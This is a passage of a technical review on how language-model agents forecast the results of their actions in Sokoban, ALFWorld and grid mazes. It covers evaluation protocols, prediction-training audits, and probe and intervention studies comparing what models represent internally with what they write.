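| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40 | 34 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37 | 33 | 22 |

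Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator, and only the two GPT-5 models did better, by 1 or 2 points. Many of these differences are small. The published usage rates imply 684 episodes per model, so a difference of less than about 5 points between two separate sets of episodes could be chance. But there is no sign of the improvement expected from an always accurate simulator.

Success fell further when Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate before acting. The agents often kept replanning without making progress, or misread what the simulator returned. Agents that called the simulator more often succeeded less often, though this may be partly because they called it more on harder tasks.

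Some of the harm may come from how the experiment counted steps. In Qian and colleagues' published procedure, each simulation uses up one of the agent's limited turns. An agent that simulated every action once could therefore take only half as many real actions. A fairer test of the simulator would give the agent the same number of real actions with and without it. The procedure also puts real and simulated results in the same history, though it labels them.

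The models are also old, and newer agents may use a simulator better. Still, this experiment shows why accurate forecasts may not lead to better choices. The agent had to decide when to simulate, choose which action to try, and remember which results were real, whereas Chen and Chen's planner forecast every candidate and attached each result to the right action.

### Errors that change the decision

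A forecast's usefulness also depends on which facts it gets right. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang and colleagues showed that a planner could succeed 97% of the time with one world model and 37% of the time with another that had the same total error. They propose measuring *decision-relevant prediction error*, which weights each fact by how much it affects the best plan.

Suppose the state consists of numbers sⱼ, such as the player's column or whether the door is open, and V(s) is the value of the best plan from state s. The weight of fact j is the average change in V when only that fact changes:

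wⱼ = average of |V(s with fact j changed) − V(s)|,

scaled so that the weights add up to 1. The error is then

decision-relevant error = average over forecast steps of Σⱼ wⱼ(ŝⱼ − sⱼ)².

In the grid world, the player's position gets about half the weight and the key's position a quarter. The rest goes to whether the player has the key and whether the door is open. The distractions get zero weight.

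The exact weights did not matter much. On 24 of the world models, giving every relevant fact the same weight predicted planning success just as well, with a rank correlation of −0.99 in both cases. A Sokoban or ALFWorld test may therefore need only a list of the facts that matter. Someone who knows the task has to make that list, because Wang and colleagues failed to estimate useful weights from data.

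The list has to be different for each task. In a second task in the same grid world, a color that had been irrelevant in the first determined which of two cells was the goal and which was a deadly hazard. With a world model that often got the color wrong, the planner succeeded 97% of the time on the first task but only 82% on the second. With another world model, which had a slightly larger total error but only in facts that neither task needed, the planner succeeded 97% of the time on both.

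The measure worked much less well for the seven small networks that learned the environment from data. One network learned only the relevant facts and had the lowest decision-relevant error of all, but the planner succeeded only 4% of the time with it, because its predictions went wrong when they built on its own earlier ones. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained a network only on random play, in which the player rarely picked up the key. After a pickup, this network predicted a value of 0.19 for "has the key", when the correct value was 1 and the planner needed at least 0.5 to open the door. The planner therefore treated the goal as unreachable and never succeeded, even though the network's average errors were small.

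Rare but important events, such as picking up the target object in ALFWorld or pushing a box into a corner in Sokoban, therefore need their own accuracy figures. An average over all moves mostly measures ordinary steps and can hide errors on these events.

In small environments, a solver can give a more direct measure of how useful the agent's forecasts are. The agent imagines the state after each candidate action, the solver chooses an action using only those imagined states, and the evaluator computes the regret of that choice in the real environment. In the Sokoban level, an agent might forecast the results of "right" and "left" correctly but wrongly imagine that "down" leaves the box stuck for good. The solver would then choose "right", with a regret of 1. If the agent got only irrelevant details wrong, the solver would still choose "down", with a regret of 0. This measure doesn't depend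 on how well a language model reads the forecasts, but it only works when the agent describes enough of the state for the solver to run.

### Does training on predictions help through its content?

Agents often improve after training to predict the next state, but two audits from 2026 suggest that much of the gain comes from something other than learning how the environment works.

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to predict the next observation. One version earned a reward when its prediction resembled the true observation. A second earned a reward when its prediction resembled an observation from an unrelated step, so it learned false facts about what actions do. A coin flip decided the third version's reward. Each version then played ALFWorld by choosing from a list of possible actions.

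| Training | Success in one attempt (%) | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts (%) | Prediction accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 56.2 | 45.8 |
| True observations | 37.3 | 83.9 | 57.0 |
| Unrelated observations | 34.6 | 83.2 | 27.3 |
| Coin flips | 30.4 | 87.2 | 52.8 |

Training on unrelated observations produced 89% of the improvement in single attempts that training on true observations did, even though it made the model's predictions much worse. Training on coin flips produced 73%. When the models had to write their own actions without a list, training on true observations led to the lowest success rate, 9.0%, compared with 14.5% and 14.3% for the other two kinds of training.

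Surprisingly, random rewards also help, and Che and colleagues don't fully explain why. All three versions learned to produce far fewer unusable actions, get stuck in loops less often, and compare alternatives more often in their reasoning. Training on random rewards also helped a related model on websites, where the number of tasks it solved at least once rose from 70 to 80 out of 201, but the researchers didn't train a version on true observations there.

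Learning the environment may still be useful despite this result. In ALFWorld, true observations improved prediction accuracy by only 11 points, so the test may have been too weak to detect a benefit. In ScienceWorld, a text environment for science experiments, accuracy rose from 37% to 72%, but every version succeeded less than 2% of the time, so a difference would be hard to see. The margins of error cover variation between tasks but not between training runs.

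Wang reached a similar conclusion in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* with a different method. Rewarding accurate predictions made training collapse. Wang also tried teaching the model the correct predictions directly, alongside ordinary training on the task. This helped the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but teaching it nonsense helped too. The table gives ALFWorld success late in training for three runs of each kind.

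| Extra exercise | Run 1 (%) | Run 2 (%) | Run 3 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 39.1 | 51.6 | 46.7 |
| True predictions | 69.3 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 60.9 |
| True predictions from the wrong steps | 76.0 | 60.4 | 48.9 | 61.8 |
| Random strings | 73.4 | 77.6 | 60.9 | 70.6 |

Extra training passes without new text gave no improvement, so more computation wasn't the reason either. Wang suggests that the exercise acts as a regularizer, keeping the model from settling too early into a narrow way of acting.

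With the 8-billion-parameter model, two of the three runs with true predictions ended with no successes, while the third reached an 85% success rate. The only run with predictions from the wrong steps reached 79%, which may be due to chance.

There is also evidence that the content of predictions can matter. Che and colleagues cite a Rubik's cube study by Gupta and colleagues (2025) in which models that had learned a better internal representation of the cube gained more from later training. The audits show only that better play after prediction training isn't by itself evidence that better predictions caused it.

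### A protocol to copy

The following protocol builds on Chen and Chen's experiment and adds controls for the problems in the other studies.

1. Collect a few hundred decisions or more from at least 100 games or levels, including some that follow mistakes. Fix the candidate actions for each decision before writing any notes. Take them from the agent's own proposals if possible, so that impossible actions are as common as in real use.
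2. Execute every candidate from the same starting state and record the true result. Use a solver to compute its cost and regret. Mark the decisions whose best action depends on something the agent couldn't have known.
3. Write all nine kinds of note from the table of single decisions, plus one that recalls earlier observations, and also test the candidates without notes. Keep the model, the prompt, the candidates and their order the same, and change nothing but the note.
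4. Report accuracy, regret and the share of impossible actions chosen. Give separate figures for the decisions marked in step 2. Compare notes on the same decisions, and calculate the margin of error by resampling whole games.
5. Check first that true results help and swapped ones hurt. If neither has any effect, the model probably isn't using the notes, and the test can't show whether its forecasts are useful.

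The other comparisons each isolate one possible reason for a gain. The last column gives the difference in accuracy for Qwen3.8-27B on single decisions.

| Comparison | What the difference measures | Qwen (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text minus no note | More text | −0.2 |
| Purpose minus neutral text | A description of the action | +1.2 |
| Own forecast minus purpose | Predicting the result | −1.2 |
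| Own forecast minus another candidate's | Having the note match the action | +7.0 |
| Corrected executability minus own forecast | Errors about which actions work | +2.3 |
| True result without objects minus own forecast | All errors about the rules | +2.8 |
| Full true result minus the version without objects | Contents of the places the agent would see | +5.8 |

The 7.0-point difference in the fourth comparison arises because mismatched notes do harm. Qwen's own forecasts were no better than having no notes, so the difference is not strong evidence that forecasting helps.

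6. Repeat the test over whole episodes, since a note that has no effect on single decisions can still help there. Include an agent that acts directly and one that compares actions without notes. Use several random seeds. With 134 games, each game is worth 0.75 points, which is too coarse to separate forecasts from recalled observations.
7. If the agent can call a simulator, don't count simulated actions against its limit of real ones. Also run a version that simulates every candidate automatically, to separate the value of the forecasts from the agent's skill in asking for them.
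8. If the claim is that prediction training improves decisions, train further versions on mismatched observations and on random rewards or text. Use at least three runs of each, and measure prediction accuracy as well as success.

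## What a mismatch shows about the model's internal picture of the world

If an agent plans "down, right" in the Sokoban level from *Dyna-Mind* and wrongly predicts that the box will reach the target, it may not know how boxes move. Or it may have applied the rules correctly after misreading the picture and thinking the target was directly below the box.

The table lists six possible causes of a false imagined state, with a test for each.

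| Possible cause | How it could produce a false forecast | Test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread current state | The agent thinks the target is at (4, 2), where "down" does put the box | Supply the true positions and ask again | Run |
| Wrong rule | The agent thinks a player above a box can push it sideways | Give the true state after "down" and ask only about "right" | Run |
| Bookkeeping slip | The agent knows the rule but loses track, and puts the player beside the box after "down" | Check each written state against the one before it | Run |
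| Guess about hidden content | Impossible in Sokoban, but an agent in ALFWorld may expect a watch on an armchair it hasn't visited | Let the agent look first, then ask again | Proposal |
| Hoped-for outcome | The agent writes what the plan is meant to achieve | Keep the board and the moves but change the goal | Proposal |
| Text that doesn't report what the network represents | The network's activations contain the box's true final position, but the agent writes another | Read the next state from the activations and compare | Run only for the current state and other present facts |

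One forecast can have several of these causes. The tests also change the prompt, which may affect more than the suspected cause.

### Misreadings, wrong rules and slips

*Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) separated misreadings, rule errors and slips in seven models that take both images and text. Each Sokoban board came as an image and as a text grid with the same information. The models had to give the coordinates of a marked cell, predict the result of one move, track the player over 5 to 20 moves, and solve the level a few moves at a time. The table gives the percentage correct, first from the image and then from the text.

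| Model | Coordinates | One move | Tracking | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 99.2 | 87.1 / 84.0 |
| GPT-6.1 | 89.7 / 99.2 | 99.4 / 98.2 | 87.9 / 86.7 | 81.3 / 85.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 23.3 / 83.3 | 50.0 / 81.0 | 43.1 / 60.4 | 5.8 / 32.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 29.6 / 81.2 | 28.7 / 28.7 | 1.7 / 2.9 | 0.4 / 0.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.8 / 24.6 | 23.7 / 30.0 | 1.9 / 30.0 | 0.4 / 5.3 |
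| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 11.2 / 24.6 | 20.7 / 22.0 | 0.8 / 2.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 0.8 / 4.2 | 19.7 / 20.3 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

The top two models make almost no mistakes about single moves, so when they fail a level, the likely reason is their search for a plan. (They did the one-move and tracking tests only on boards of 6 by 6 and 8 by 8 cells.)

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking mainly misreads the board. It predicted single moves much better from text than from images, and printing coordinates along the edges of the image raised its coordinate score from 23.3% to 75.4%, which suggests that it miscounts rows and columns. Zhang and colleagues checked this diagnosis by training only the part of the model that processes images on board-reading exercises. The model's coordinate score rose to 90.8%, and its success in Sokoban rose from 5.8% to 20.4%. The same exercises didn't help a model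 that had trouble applying the rules.

The four other open models did little better on single moves than the 20% expected from guessing, even from text. Zhang and colleagues therefore classify them as limited by rule application. But three of the four were right 89% to 98% of the time when told what was in the two cells ahead of the player. These three can predict what happens when there is a wall behind a box. They fail to find the box and the wall on the board, so their wrong forecasts are poor evidence of a false belief about boxes.

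Poor planning can hide misreading. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had to write a whole Sokoban solution in one reply, working from an image cost it only 7.6 percentage points, because it solved few levels from text either. In an easier maze game, the cost was 35.1 points. (The paper's abstract gives 37.7, but that figure comes from mazes played over several turns.)

A text grid can be a poor way to supply the true state. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct named the object in a marked cell 62.1% of the time from an image but only 27.5% of the time from text. It is safer to state the positions directly, as one prompt in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* does with a line such as "Player (P) is at (4,3)".

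Asking an agent to state the rules isn't enough to find out which rules it uses to make predictions. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models simulated games from formal descriptions, some of which lacked necessary rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the next states as if the missing rules were there, even though it pointed out the gaps when the researchers asked it directly whether the description contained mistakes.

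Stated rules are still useful when someone checks them against the agent's predictions. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) includes a prompt that makes an agent list the cause-and-effect rules it believes and open questions that would affect its next action. A separate step verifies the rules, answers the questions, and gives the agent the results before it acts. The paper uses this to improve decisions, but an experimenter could also compare each stated rule with the agent's predictions for single moves.

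Bookkeeping errors appear when an agent gets single moves right but makes mistakes over a sequence. In an example from *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3 8B tracks people's positions on a number line. Person C starts at 3, moves 5 to the left and later 3 more to the left, ending at −5. The model puts C at 6, which is to the right of the starting point, even though C only moved left.

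Zhang and colleagues count an error only when a reported position doesn't follow from the model's previous answer, so that they don't count one mistake many times. If a model has wrongly put a person at 9, and the person then moves 3 to the left, an answer of 6 doesn't count as a new error.

The same model can have different weaknesses in different games. *LEAD* (2026) separates choosing the wrong move from updating the state incorrectly after a move. OpenAI's o4-mini mostly made update errors in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces, but mostly chose wrong moves in Tower of Hanoi. The paper attributes part of the difference to notation, because each disk in Tower of Hanoi has its own number, which makes the state easier to update. *SokoBench* (2026) found that counting mistakes caused most of the errors in its Sokoban problems, and that models sometimes described states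 that the rules make unreachable. An impossible state in an agent's reasoning may therefore come from a miscount rather than a wrong idea of what walls do.

### Guesses and hopes

To find out whether a false forecast was a guess about hidden content, an experimenter can check the log to see whether the agent had seen the place before and, if it hadn't, let it look. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) lets a model query the real environment before it commits to a forecast, as long as the query changes nothing. The paper uses these queries to improve forecasts, but they would also work as a test. If an agent predicts correctly after looking into a drawer, its only problem was not knowing what was inside, but if its forecast is still wrong, something else caused the error.

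Testing whether the goal biases an agent's predictions requires changing the goal while keeping the moves the same. In the Sokoban level, the moves "down, right" leave the player at (3, 2) and the box at (4, 2) wherever the target is. The experimenter could ask for the result with the target at (4, 3), with the target at (4, 1), and with no target. An agent that predicts the box will be at (4, 3) every time probably has a rule wrong or has made a slip. An agent that predicts the box will be on the target for both target positions is predicting what it is supposed to achieve. The experimenter has to supply the moves, because an agent that chose its own would change its plan along with the goal.

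The test also works in ALFWorld. An agent going to an armchair might imagine a watch there when its task is to find a watch, and a book when its task is to find a book. The armchair's contents don't depend on the task, so a large change in what the agent imagines suggests that it is imagining what it needs to find rather than what is likely to be there. A small change is reasonable, though, because being asked to find a book suggests that there is one somewhere in the house.

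Models often forecast success for impossible actions, but this alone doesn't show that the goal influences the forecast. They may be describing the action's usual result. Video models for robots have a similar bias. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), the instruction specifies that a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the video model Wan2.2 shows the robot lifting it. Wan2.2 isn't a language agent, and this example also doesn't show whether the error comes from the goal or from the action's usual result.

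### What a probe can show

The remaining possibility is that the agent's text doesn't match what its network represents. Researchers study this with probes. They run the model on many situations, record its activations (the numbers inside the network) at a chosen layer and word, and train a small classifier to predict a known fact from them. For a list of activations h, the simplest probe computes

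probabilities = softmax(Wh + b),

where training sets W and b, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. If the probe works on situations it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the fact.

A powerful probe might work out a fact itself instead of reading it from the model's activations, so probing experiments need controls. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses several in its study of ordinary language models reading long sequences generated by random processes with hidden states. An ideal observer would track the probability of each hidden state, and linear probes recovered these probabilities from the activations better than probes trained on shuffled or random targets did. The paper also compares the results with those expected if the model tracked only the probabilities of the next symbol. For one process,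 the hidden-state and next-symbol probabilities are linearly equivalent, so no linear probe could tell them apart, and the activations showed no advantage for the hidden-state probabilities.

Even a good probe shows only that information is available, and the network may not use it when choosing an action. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about probes for future events, noting that a readable hint of what comes later may be evidence of planning or may just help the model predict the current word. To show that a network uses some information, one has to change that information and see whether the network's behavior changes.

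### The belief-action gap in a small maze

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used probes on the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. The agent had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a fixed 9-by-9 grid with 39 walkable cells. At every step it saw the entire grid as text with coordinate labels, but not its earlier moves. The researchers collected 200 episodes with 3,194 decisions.

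They trained probes to predict three facts about the current state: the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. One set read the last three tokens of the prompt, before any reasoning, and another read the last three tokens of the reasoning, just before the action. The table gives the probes' accuracy on states they hadn't seen in training.

| Fact | Before reasoning (%) | After reasoning (%) |
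|---|---|---|
| Has the key | 100.0 | 89.5 |
| Door is open | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Exact position | 34.8 | 13.1 |
| Position within one cell | 95.5 | 60.8 |
| Position within two cells | 99.0 | 83.5 |

Guessing would get the exact position right 2.6% of the time, so the activations contained a rough position at both points, though it was much harder to read after reasoning. This doesn't show that the model had lost the information, which may have been in other parts of the network or stored in a form the probes couldn't read.

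Okcu and colleagues then asked whether the agent's actions suited the positions the probes had read. They first estimated how much the agent valued each state from the actions it chose, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The *belief-action gap* is

(expected value of the best action) − (expected value of the action taken),

where both expectations average over the states the probe considers possible. In an example the researchers constructed, moving up has an expected value of 3.95 and moving right 2.47. An agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48.

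The average gap was 0.467 when the model chose an action without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Its actions therefore fitted the decoded beliefs better after reasoning, even though those beliefs were less precise. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the improvement didn't come simply from a more precise picture of the environment.

That conclusion is plausible, but the gap can also shrink because the decoded belief becomes less certain. Suppose moving up is worth 2 in position A and 0 in position B, and moving right is worth 0 in A and 2 in B. If the probe gives A a probability of 100%, an agent that moves right has a gap of 2. If the probe gives each position a probability of 50%, both moves are worth 1 on average and the gap is 0, even though the agent made the same move.

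Okcu and colleagues also report the value of knowing the true state before choosing, which rose from 0.214 to 0.314. This rise offsets half of the fall in the gap. In states that the probes hadn't seen in training, it offsets three quarters of the fall. The estimated values are also rough. They predicted 29.2% of the agent's actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

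These probes read the current state, so they can't show whether the network contains a forecast of the next one. Okcu and colleagues also wrote 38 questions for the model to answer directly, and some are about whether a given move would hit a wall, where the agent would be afterward, and whether it would then have the key. However, they publish no accuracy figures for these questions. Such figures would be valuable because they would give a transition forecast for every move in a state where the model also has to act.

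A probe for the next position would also be useful, but if it can read the current position and the intended move, it could work out the next position by itself. It would therefore need to outperform a control, a simple program that combines those two readings.

In three decisions, the agent walked into a wall, but when the researchers separately asked it about the same grid, it correctly said that the direction was blocked. Three cases are too few to show how common this is, and the separate question may have made the model check something it hadn't checked when it acted. Still, the cases show that a bad move doesn't prove the model can't recognize the wall.

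Okcu and colleagues also stopped the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, and changes of preference had little to do with corrected facts. The researchers asked the model about four neighboring walls, the key and the door. Across 682 changes of preferred move, the correctness of any of these answers changed only 14 times. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct.

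### Maps, hidden cards and unspoken words

An earlier study by some of the same researchers looked in more detail at what the same model's activations contain. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict what was in each cell of grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, then combined the predictions into maps. The maps were about 75% accurate before the model reasoned and 60% after. They showed roughly where the agent and the goal were, but blurred both over several cells and often missed walls.

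Arghal and colleagues then judged each move against the map the probe had decoded. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on that map. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate internal picture rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

The evidence for this is weaker than the percentage suggests. On an open grid, two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so many wrong moves would count as right even on an unrelated map. The percentage was in fact highest on fairly open grids, at 88.4%, and lowest in dense mazes, at 37.4%. For every grid size, the agent's moves also fit the real grid at least as well as the decoded maps. On 7-by-7 grids, for example, 97.3% of moves were right on the real grid and 90.1% on the decoded map. A useful control would be to judge the same moves against maps with equally large random errors.

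Another probe, used to test for plans, read the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterward. It read all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time before the model reasoned, compared with 0.1% for guessing. This is evidence that the network contains some information about the future, but the probe read only moves, not the states they lead to.

In mazes where everything is visible, a model can answer questions by looking at the grid again. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested models on facts they had to infer. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B played three kinds of game: simple two-action games against an opponent with a hidden strategy, a version of poker with hidden cards, and The Chameleon, in which one player tries to hide that they don't know a secret word. The researchers compared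 linear probes with the models' answers to direct questions.

The probes were more accurate for every kind of hidden fact except one of the five, the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder readout. A linear predictor given only the raw facts in the prompt did nearly as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which mostly requires counting past actions. But the predictor stayed near chance for facts that require more calculation, such as the game's equilibrium. For those facts, the probe was apparently reading something the network had computed.

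This is the best evidence here that a model can represent more than its answers show. But the probes had an advantage because they were trained on many examples labeled with the true answer, while the model answered without any. The probes could learn which answers were common and how to correct for regular biases in the activations. A fairer test would use the same examples to correct the model's stated answers too.

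In the maze, by contrast, questions worked better than probes. On 15 states from the study by Okcu and colleagues, the model's answers about neighboring walls were all correct, while the probes were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. So neither method is always better for finding out what a model can represent.

Sobotka and colleagues also calculated that a player who trusted the probe and chose the best reply would have earned more than the model in about 95% of the two-action games. Acting on the models' stated beliefs, though these were less accurate, would also have led to better play. Part of the problem was a preference for the letter A. When the best action was called A, the model often gave that action a probability above 90%, but it was much less reliable when the best action was called B.

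These models had to reply with just the letter of an action, so the result doesn't show how well they would have used their beliefs after writing out their reasoning. In a separate test, the newer GPT-5.4 mini nearly closed the gap in games with two actions, but the gap returned in games with three.

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) looked for ideas that a reasoning model never writes down. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against five kinds of opponent. They used a method called the Jacobian lens to estimate which words each activation was making more likely. In one round, words such as "exploit" appeared in these estimates 605 tokens before the model wrote that the opponent might be exploiting it. In about 70% of rounds, words related to punishment appeared in the estimates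 but never in the text.

The second figure is hard to interpret because the readout lists 20 candidate words at every position of a long text, which gives a group of related words many chances to appear. A comparison with unrelated groups of words would show how much of the 70% is noise.

### Editing the text and editing the activations

Interventions can show which information affects the model's choice, which probes can't do. Okcu and colleagues first changed the text, giving the model the grid from one decision and part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. The model then gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that reasoning had led to, and only 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made on that grid.

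In another experiment, the researchers added a sentence telling the model that it had looked at the grid again and that its second choice was the correct move. The table covers 201 cases in which the second choice wasn't the move the model eventually made.

| Probability of its eventual move before the insertion | Cases in which it switched to the suggested move (%) |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100 |
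| 70% to 85% | 92.5 |
| 85% to 95% | 90.0 |
| 95% or more | 62.5 |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time, so the effect came mostly from the sentence's content. But the inserted sentence named a move rather than describing a consequence, so the experiment doesn't show that a false imagined state would redirect the agent in the same way.

Editing activations had much less effect. The researchers edited at most the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where they could tell how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing a small part of the activations with those from another decision never produced the intended move. Replacing all the activations for those tokens at one layer produced it in 20.8% of cases.

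The activations matter too, because text can affect a choice only through the activations it produces. An added sentence changes them in every layer. Arghal and colleagues showed the importance of changing every layer by copying activations between grids with the agent or the goal in different places. Copying them at one layer changed the move in none of 456 attempts, while copying them at all layers was always effective. The information was apparently spread over many layers, so narrow edits left most of it intact.

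The edits by Okcu and colleagues also targeted the choice of move, not the agent's decoded position, so they don't show whether the agent uses that position. Sobotka and colleagues edited beliefs directly, using the directions their probes had found. In the two-action games, this moved the model's behavior toward what it would do against the opponent the edit suggested in around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In poker, GPT-OSS-20B stayed at about chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' play more strongly but didn't consistently earn them more.

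### Three readings

A model that makes false forecasts can still have a world model, in the sense that it represents something about its environment. Probes have found positions, maps and inferred facts about opponents, and the best of these results survived controls. If having a world model means being able to predict what its actions do, the evidence varies by model and task. Several small open models barely beat chance on single Sokoban moves, while Gemini 3.8 Flash made no mistakes in the same test. The probes don't settle whether a model can make such predictions, because they read the present state, hidden facts or upcoming moves, and predicting a transition requires something more.

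A fluent description of a consequence in an agent's reasoning is no evidence of foresight until the agent has shown that it can predict similar transitions. If it can't, its forecasts may be plausible text that happens to mention the right objects.

A mismatch may also mean that the model has correct information that it leaves out of its writing. The results from the strategic games support this for facts that the model has to infer, and the three walks into a wall show that a model can give correct information when asked but not use it in a decision. A model can also reach a correct conclusion and then drop it. The agent that Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied often failed to recognize an opponent that copied its previous move. In 94.6% of the rounds in which the model settled on the wrong opponent, it had identified the right one earlier in its reasoning.

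If this reading is right, an agent that never mentions that a push will trap the box may still represent the danger, so its silence is only weak evidence that it failed to foresee the trap. But even if a probe finds that the model represents the danger, that doesn't prove the agent took it into account. It is better to also ask the agent directly what the push will do, though the question may prompt it to work out a consequence it hadn't already worked out.

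The third possibility is that the written state is part of the computation. A language model reads its own earlier words as it writes, so a position it wrote down can serve as working memory. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) compares such words to variables in a program. Replacing the intermediate values in a model's reasoning with random ones changed its later calculations and answers, while removing the words around the values did little harm. In Mouseli and Moayedi's experiments, agents also followed reasoning written for a different history. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that deleting a sentence could shift the model's predictions many sentences later.

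These experiments give this reading the strongest causal support of the three, at least for models that reason at length before acting. It may also explain why Okcu and colleagues found it harder to read the agent's position after the agent had reasoned. Once the agent has written down what it needs, the last few tokens may mainly need to encode the next move. This is a guess, and nobody has checked whether the decline in how well the position can be read is larger when the text states the position.

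*State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the reasoning text a model uses as working memory lets the next step of a computation proceed and needn't explain the earlier steps. The text can leave out most of the computation, and a phrase may have a function for the model that differs from its meaning to a reader. If an agent writes "the box will be on the target", that sentence may guide its next move even if the forecast is false and other parts of the network contain the correct position.

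A written consequence may therefore influence the action, but it may not be everything the agent foresees. Since the preferred move in the maze usually settled about halfway through the text, a consequence that appears late may justify a choice the model has already made.

An experimenter can test whether an imagined consequence influences an agent's decision by changing only that consequence in the agent's text. Suppose an agent is about to push a box up and writes that the box will still be free to move. The experimenter replaces this with a statement that the box will be stuck against the wall, without naming a move, and lets the agent continue. If the agent chooses another move, and a neutral edit of the same length doesn't change its choice, the imagined consequence was influencing the decision. If it pushes the box anyway, it may have ignored the sentence or recognized the edit as false.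 Running the test with both true and false replacements would help distinguish these cases.
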